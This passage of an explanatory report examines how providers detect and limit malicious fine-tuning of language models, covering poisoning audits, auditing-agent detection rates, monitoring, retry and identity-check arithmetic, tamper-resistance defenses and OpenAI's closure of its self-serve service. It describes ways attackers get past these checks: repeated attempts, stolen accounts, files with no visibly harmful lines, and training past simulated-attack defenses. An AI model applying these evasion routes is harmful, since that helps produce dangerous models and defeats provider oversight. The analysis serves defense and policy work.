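Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into ordinary medical examples and trained a model with half a billion parameters on the mixture. The score separated contaminated models from clean ones almost perfectly, even when only 1 percent of the examples were harmful. A comparison method based on the model's written answers detected no contamination until 7.5 percent of the examples were harmful. Harmless changes, such as giving the model a lawyer's manner, didn't raise the score.

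The method has so far worked under fairly favorable conditions. The test prompts came from the same field as the harmful advice, and a provider might not be able to guess that field. None of the four models had more than 2 billion parameters, and detection was noticeably worse on one of them. It was also worse with a small form of low-rank adaptation, which changes the model less. With that form, a contaminated model scored higher than a clean one 82 to 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Low-rank adaptation is common in commercial fine-tuning, so this may be a serious limitation. Parekh considers tests on models of 70 billion parameters or more the most important still to be done.

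Both methods need access to the model's parameters, which a provider has but the hospital doesn't. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) is designed for an auditor who can only send requests to the original and fine-tuned models and see the probabilities of their most likely next words. The method doesn't need the training file, so a hospital worried about a dishonest contractor could hire an outside auditor to look for poisoning. But the auditor has to start with a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. If the contractor had tampered with how the model writes about drug doses and nobody had listed that task, the method might miss the poisoning.

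People find this kind of audit difficult too. *Diff Mining* (2026), which also compares a model's output probabilities with those of the original model, describes an earlier exercise in which teams looked for 52 hidden biases in a model. Some teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring covers the requests people actually make, including those that testers didn't think to try before release. This matters most for a model that misbehaves on a particular cue. An attacker must eventually use the cue to benefit from it, which gives the provider a chance to spot the harmful request or the answer. That chance is smaller if both are disguised, and the model may already have helped with something dangerous by the time the provider notices.

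OpenAI says in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that it continuously runs automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitors how customers use them, but it doesn't give a detection rate for either. It is more specific about GPT-5, where it sorts requests by risk. An organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to the model. A week gives the furniture shop time to find and block an abusive visitor, but it could also give a malicious customer time to get what they wanted. OpenAI may also limit or block a suspicious account under its general rules.

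While Fraser and colleagues were testing GPT-4o mini, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning. The researchers thought ten questions about promoting political beliefs had triggered the warning, and they dropped those questions when they couldn't resolve the matter before their deadline. The test also includes requests for help with terrorism and financial crime, but the warning concerned only politics, possibly because the model refused most of the other requests. The case shows that OpenAI monitors how customers use its models and can mistake safety research for misuse.

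Monitoring will matter more after January 2027, when OpenAI stops taking fine-tuning jobs but keeps existing fine-tuned models running until it retires their base models. Monitoring and repeated tests will then be the only checks left for those fine-tuned models. OpenAI could apply newer tests to models that passed an older one, and an auditing agent would be far better at this if it had the original training file. When it could only question the two models, the 2025 agent caught 1.4 percent of attacks at a 1 percent false positive rate.

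## How much do these checks reduce malicious fine-tuning together?

No provider appears to have published how many malicious fine-tuning jobs it stops. Anthropic publishes counts of banned accounts, appeals, reports of child sexual abuse material and requests from law enforcement, according to *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies' safety practices. Anthropic also reports on emerging threats and, under EU law, on content moderation in parts of its Claude.ai service. None of these disclosures includes a count of fine-tuning jobs, so outsiders have to estimate the combined effect of the checks from experiments and assumptions.

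The two illustrations below take their detection rate from the 2025 study of auditing agents. The numbers of customers and attempts are invented.

### Illustration 1: ten malicious jobs among 10,000

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 10 are malicious. It audits every job with an agent that detects 56 percent of malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, as in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. On average, the result would be:

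Malicious jobs caught: 10 × 0.56 = 5.6

Harmless jobs flagged: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

The provider would catch about six malicious jobs, miss about four and flag about 100 harmless ones. Only about 5 percent of the flagged jobs would be malicious. If π is the share of all jobs that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the chance that a flagged job is malicious is:

P(malicious | flagged) = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

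In this example π is 0.001. If one job in ten were malicious, 86 percent of the same agent's flags would be correct. False alarms outnumber correct flags mainly because malicious customers are rare, so even a much better agent would produce many false alarms.

The provider therefore can't fairly close an account because of one flag. Someone has to review the flagged jobs, and 106 one-hour reviews would take one person almost three weeks. A large service would need several reviewers. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) reported that customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models since August 2023. If the total was 240,000, OpenAI handled about 1,000 jobs a day, and a 1 percent false positive rate would have flagged about ten harmless ones each day.

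The provider can choose a stricter or looser threshold. The table uses the agent's best results at three false positive rates.

| False positive rate in the study | Malicious jobs caught, out of 10 | Harmless jobs flagged, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 | 0 |
| 1% | 5.6 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 500 |

Raising the false positive rate from 1 to 5 percent would catch fewer than 0.5 more malicious jobs on average and flag 400 more harmless ones. The first row's apparent advantage is uncertain because its zero false positive rate comes from only 100 audits of harmless models. An agent that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless models would have about a 5 percent chance of raising no false alarms in 100 independent audits, and in this example it would flag 300 harmless jobs.

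The 56 percent figure could be too low, because every malicious job in the study had already got past OpenAI's defenses, whereas some real customers would probably upload openly harmful files. If five of ten malicious customers did so and data screening stopped them all, the agent would catch 56 percent of the other five, or 2.8, and the two checks together would stop 7.8 of the ten. The figure could also be too high, because customers who knew about the agent could prepare for it.

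A second check with the same error rates could help the provider either catch more malicious jobs or flag fewer harmless ones. If the two checks made mistakes independently and the provider acted when either raised a flag, it would catch 8.1 malicious jobs and act on 199 harmless ones. If it acted only when both raised a flag, it would catch 3.1 malicious jobs and act on one harmless job.

### Illustration 2: repeated attempts

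A malicious customer can try again after a rejection. If each attempt passes with a probability of 0.44, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is:

P(at least one passes) = 1 − 0.56ⁿ

A single malicious attempt succeeds 44 percent of the time, and at least one of three attempts succeeds 82 percent of the time. The table shows how much a better detection rate would lower these figures.

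| Detection rate | One attempt | Three attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 44% | 82% | 99.7% |
| 80% | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 95% | 5% | 14% | 40% |

An attacker with three attempts against the check that catches 80 percent of malicious attempts succeeds slightly more often than an attacker with one attempt against the check that catches 56 percent. A provider may therefore gain more from limiting customers to one attempt, if it can enforce that limit, than from using a much better detector.

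This is the main contribution of an identity check, which makes it harder for a banned customer to return with a new account. Suppose each new account costs c and each attempt passes with probability q. The average cost of getting one malicious job through is:

Expected cost = c / q

If each attempt has a 0.44 chance of success (q), a malicious customer needs 2.3 attempts on average. Success then costs about $2.30 if an account costs $1, and about $455 if an account costs $200. With $200 accounts and a 95 percent detection rate, it would cost $4,000. The total is the account price multiplied by the number of attempts, so a stronger identity check makes every later check more valuable. A check by text message alone would add little, since fake phone verifications sell for cents in many countries.

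The calculation assumes that the provider closes the account of anyone it catches. If it only rejects the file, the customer can try again from the same account, and c is close to zero. But closing accounts automatically would also close those of the 100 harmless customers in the first illustration, so the identity check needs human review to be both fair and effective.

### When the checks fail together

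Attempts by the same customer are unlikely to be independent. The 56 percent detection rate is an average over eight kinds of attack, some much harder for the agent to detect than others. In the extreme case, the agent would always catch 56 percent of malicious customers and never catch the rest, however often they tried. A customer who tried three times would then have a 44 percent chance of succeeding at least once, the same as a customer who tried once. Customers who learned from each rejection could do better, perhaps even better than the 82 percent expected from three independent attempts.

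After a provider catches one malicious job, it can search for other accounts that use the same payment card or for nearly identical files. This makes the attacker's next attempt more likely to fail.

Different checks can also miss the same malicious jobs. If three independent checks each missed 44 percent of malicious jobs, only 8.5 percent would get past all three. But if all three look for harmful content in the same file, a file with no visibly harmful lines could get past all of them, and the figure might stay near 44 percent. A test of the finished model, or a record of which model wrote the examples, would probably help more than another classifier because it uses different evidence.

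Stolen accounts cause a similar problem. The thief gets the owner's verified identity, permission to fine-tune and good payment history, so one stolen credential can defeat three apparently separate checks. Screening and tests of the model don't depend on the account, so they would work as well as before.

### The open-weight alternative

A customer whom every provider rejects can still download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on chips they own or rent. Companies also sell help with this. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes a service in which customers write the training program and the company runs the machines. Customers can train open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi with supervised or reinforcement learning, and they own the result. Google also fine-tunes open models such as Llama 3.1, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.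 These companies could check their customers, but customers can avoid those checks by fine-tuning a model themselves.

Checks on commercial models therefore deny malicious customers only the capability gap, meaning what they could do with a fine-tuned commercial model but not with a fine-tuned open-weight one. Of the six malicious customers caught in the first illustration, those who could carry out their plans with an open-weight model would lose mainly time and convenience. That loss may be enough to stop someone casual or unskilled, but it is a small obstacle for a well-equipped group.

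In late 2026, the best open-weight models were some months behind the strongest public commercial models on general tests, though the gap may be wider or narrower for a particular dangerous skill. A successful refusal therefore usually delays access to a given level of capability rather than preventing it. A delay of months can still be useful, for example by giving software companies time to fix weaknesses that the stronger model could find.

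However, the commercial models that customers may fine-tune are often old. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) listed o4-mini and three versions of GPT-4.1 as the models OpenAI offered for fine-tuning in November 2025. OpenAI has since retired o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1, which leaves two models from April 2025. Open-weight models that trail the leading models of late 2026 by months are probably well ahead of both. If so, the checks on OpenAI's last fine-tuning jobs deny attackers almost no capability that they couldn't get from an open-weight model, though the checks still keep OpenAI from running a harmful model itself. They matter more at a provider that offers a recent model for fine-tuning.

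### How long built-in resistance lasts

Developers could make the open-weight alternative less dangerous by releasing models that resist harmful fine-tuning. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b without such safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute. Researchers have proposed many methods, but evidence from 2026 suggests that the protection usually does not last.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifteen defenses and sorts them into two groups by aim. Some try to keep the model from learning harmful answers. Others let it learn them but try to make its general abilities collapse in the process, leaving the attacker with a harmful model that isn't much use.

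Several of these defenses simulate an attack while the developer is still training the model. Their goal has this general form:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′)

θ stands for the parameters the developer will release, and L_align is low when the model is both safe and useful. θ′ stands for the parameters after a short simulated attack, and R penalizes whatever the developer wants to prevent in the attacked model, such as compliance with harmful requests. λ sets the weight of this penalty. If the simulation lasts one training step, the formula places no direct constraint on how the model behaves after a thousand steps. The developer has to choose the simulation's length before release, and an attacker can then train for longer.

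Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defenses to four open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same harmful data for three passes, using three training settings, and tested it at 21 points during training. A separate model scored, from 0 to 1, how useful the answers to 1,000 harmful prompts were for the harmful purpose. The researchers measured capability with 600 ordinary questions.

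The harmfulness score rose in all 72 runs with a defended model, by an average of 0.372. In most runs it was already rising during the first pass, over about the same stretch of training as for undefended models. On Llama 3.1, in the setting with the largest training steps, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one.

The table shows how differently the defenses could fail, using results from that same setting.

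| Defense and model | Harmfulness, start to end | Capability, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen 3 | 0.241 at the end, after a peak of 0.363 | 0.455 to 0.255 |

The first result would suit an attacker best, because the model became both more harmful and more capable. The third is closer to what a defender wants, because the model lost almost half its capability score. One defense, VAA, kept Zephyr's harmfulness at or below 0.069 in every test. But the defended model started with a capability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary version, and few developers would release a model that had lost so much capability.

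Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, on small models and with one harmful dataset, so the exact figures could change. They left nine of the fifteen defenses untested and can't tell whether VAA would have protected Zephyr for longer than three passes. Still, their results show that a developer shouldn't treat resistance to a short attack as evidence of lasting protection.

A provider that runs the training itself can limit the number of passes over the data, mix in safety examples, or give suspicious examples less weight, as Antibody does, and the customer can't remove these protections. A defense may therefore be useful on a fine-tuning service even if it would soon fail on a model that anyone can download.

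### OpenAI closes its service

The strictest measure is to stop offering fine-tuning. OpenAI is doing this in stages.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer create jobs |
| October 23, 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini shut down |
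| January 6, 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer create jobs |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down, along with models fine-tuned from them |

A customer who trains GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will have about a week to use the result. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's general shutdown, but customers without it will have to switch models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that they will have no OpenAI model left to retrain.

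OpenAI says it is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because customers need it less than they used to. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats. In the email, OpenAI also described methods based on prompts, the instructions sent with each request, as "now cheaper and faster." Customers guessed at other reasons. One on OpenAI's forum, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, suspected that OpenAI was trying to save money, and another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, thought it was short of chips.

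Neither the quoted email nor OpenAI's published timetable mentions safety. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 instead of the usual six, and its policy allows it to retire a model early for safety or compliance reasons. But OpenAI didn't explain the short notice, so it isn't good evidence of a safety motive either.

The closure will prevent malicious fine-tuning through OpenAI's self-serve platform more reliably than any check could. But customers will still be able to fine-tune OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which offers the service separately.

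### Fine-tuning at other companies

Google has continued to add fine-tuning for newer models. It previewed fine-tuning for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash in mid-2026 and made it generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Customers can also continue training a model they have already fine-tuned. Three Gemini 4 models became generally available earlier in November. Google's announcements list their features in detail, from file formats to computer use, but don't mention fine-tuning.

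Anthropic has offered much less access to fine-tuning. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that customers could fine-tune only Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon's Bedrock service. Sawers reported in May 2026 that Bedrock still offered fine-tuning for Claude, without naming a model.

| Company | Recent models | Fine-tuning available |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 series | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for active existing customers until January 6, 2027 |
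| Google | Gemini 4 series | Gemini 3.8 Flash; none announced for Gemini 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon, as of November 2025 |
| Amazon | Nova series | Nova models, plus Claude through Bedrock |
| Microsoft | Sells OpenAI's models | GPT-4.1 generally and GPT-5 in a private preview, as of May 2026 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all appear to keep their strongest current models out of ordinary fine-tuning. This limits what a malicious customer could gain, but the companies may be doing it for commercial or technical reasons. Google, for example, may just add fine-tuning to each generation some time after its release. *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* came from a customer who was already running fine-tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in a live product. Google planned to shut that model down in June 2026, and none of its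 successors could yet be fine-tuned.

### What honest customers lose

The benefits of fine-tuning were large for some companies. OpenAI's 2024 announcement gives three examples, all of them chosen to promote the service:

- Indeed, a job site, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain its job recommendations. This shortened its prompts by 80 percent and helped it go from less than one million messages a month to about 20 million.
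- SK Telecom, a Korean phone company, worked with OpenAI for several weeks to fine-tune GPT-4 for customer service. The quality of its conversation summaries rose by 35 percent, and satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5.
- Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, had OpenAI train a model on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of legal material. Lawyers preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97 percent of the time.

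These comparisons are with models that are now obsolete, so they don't show how much a company would lose by switching from a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to an ordinary GPT-6 model. The furniture shop would probably lose little, because it could put its style rules and a few good replies in the prompt, and a recent model would most likely follow them.

A company that sends very many short requests could lose more without fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had cut Indeed's prompts from 1,000 tokens to 200, going back to the longer prompts would add 16 billion tokens a month at 20 million messages. Whether this costs more overall depends on the new model's price. Prompts might also be less dependable than fine-tuning for a research group that trains classifiers on violent messages, or a hospital that wants the same format in every note.

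Opinions differ on how many such customers remain. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers quotes, argues that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with better prompts and tools. Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells monitoring for AI systems, thinks a few specialized firms are training models more than ever while everyone else improves the software around the model. The specialized firms can usually move to open-weight models. If they do, the closure will also move some harmless fine-tuning to places with fewer checks, where there may be nobody testing whether a careless customer's model has lost its safeguards.

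Customers also lose work they have already paid for. One developer in the OpenAI thread asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini had been wasted. The developer can reuse the training data but not the trained model.

### Closure or vetted access

In the first illustration, closing the service would stop all ten malicious jobs instead of about six, though some of the additional four or so would move to an open-weight model anyway. It would also refuse 9,990 harmless jobs instead of flagging 100 for review. This is a poor trade for an old or weak model, but it could be worthwhile for a model so capable that a single malicious version might do enormous damage.

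A provider could instead offer fine-tuning only to a small number of vetted customers. AI companies already vet customers for cybersecurity work, though these programs cover access to models rather than training. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for approved defenders. Google requires customers to join an approved list before they can use the cyber versions of Gemini 4. According to Google Cloud, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lifts some default restrictions for verified organizations that do defensive work.

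OpenAI's assisted fine-tuning, announced in 2024, is a closer precedent. OpenAI staff worked directly with customers such as SK Telecom on data, training and evaluation. OpenAI presented this as technical help, but such a process would also let a provider learn where the examples came from and why the customer wanted to train on them. A malicious customer would have to keep up a convincing story for weeks with staff who could question it.

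Small programs are also easier to check. A provider with enough staff to review the 106 flagged jobs in the first illustration could review every job in a program of about that size. The reviewers wouldn't depend on an agent that misses 44 percent of malicious jobs, and a 1 percent false positive rate would produce about one false alarm. They would still need source records and tests of the finished model, because reviewers make mistakes too, particularly with files that contain no visibly harmful lines.

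Vetting protects less against careless and deceived customers, who could pass every background check. Approved organizations are also attractive targets for credential theft, because a thief would gain access that few others have.

These checks burden small customers most. A provider that spends weeks on each applicant will probably prefer a phone company with 30 million subscribers to a furniture shop or a two-person laboratory. Providers could reduce this burden by matching the checks to the model, with ordinary self-service for models that open-weight rivals have already overtaken and vetted access for stronger ones. They would have to revise the boundary often. Google made one such change outside language models in November 2026, when it removed the approval requirement for AlphaGenome, its genetics model.
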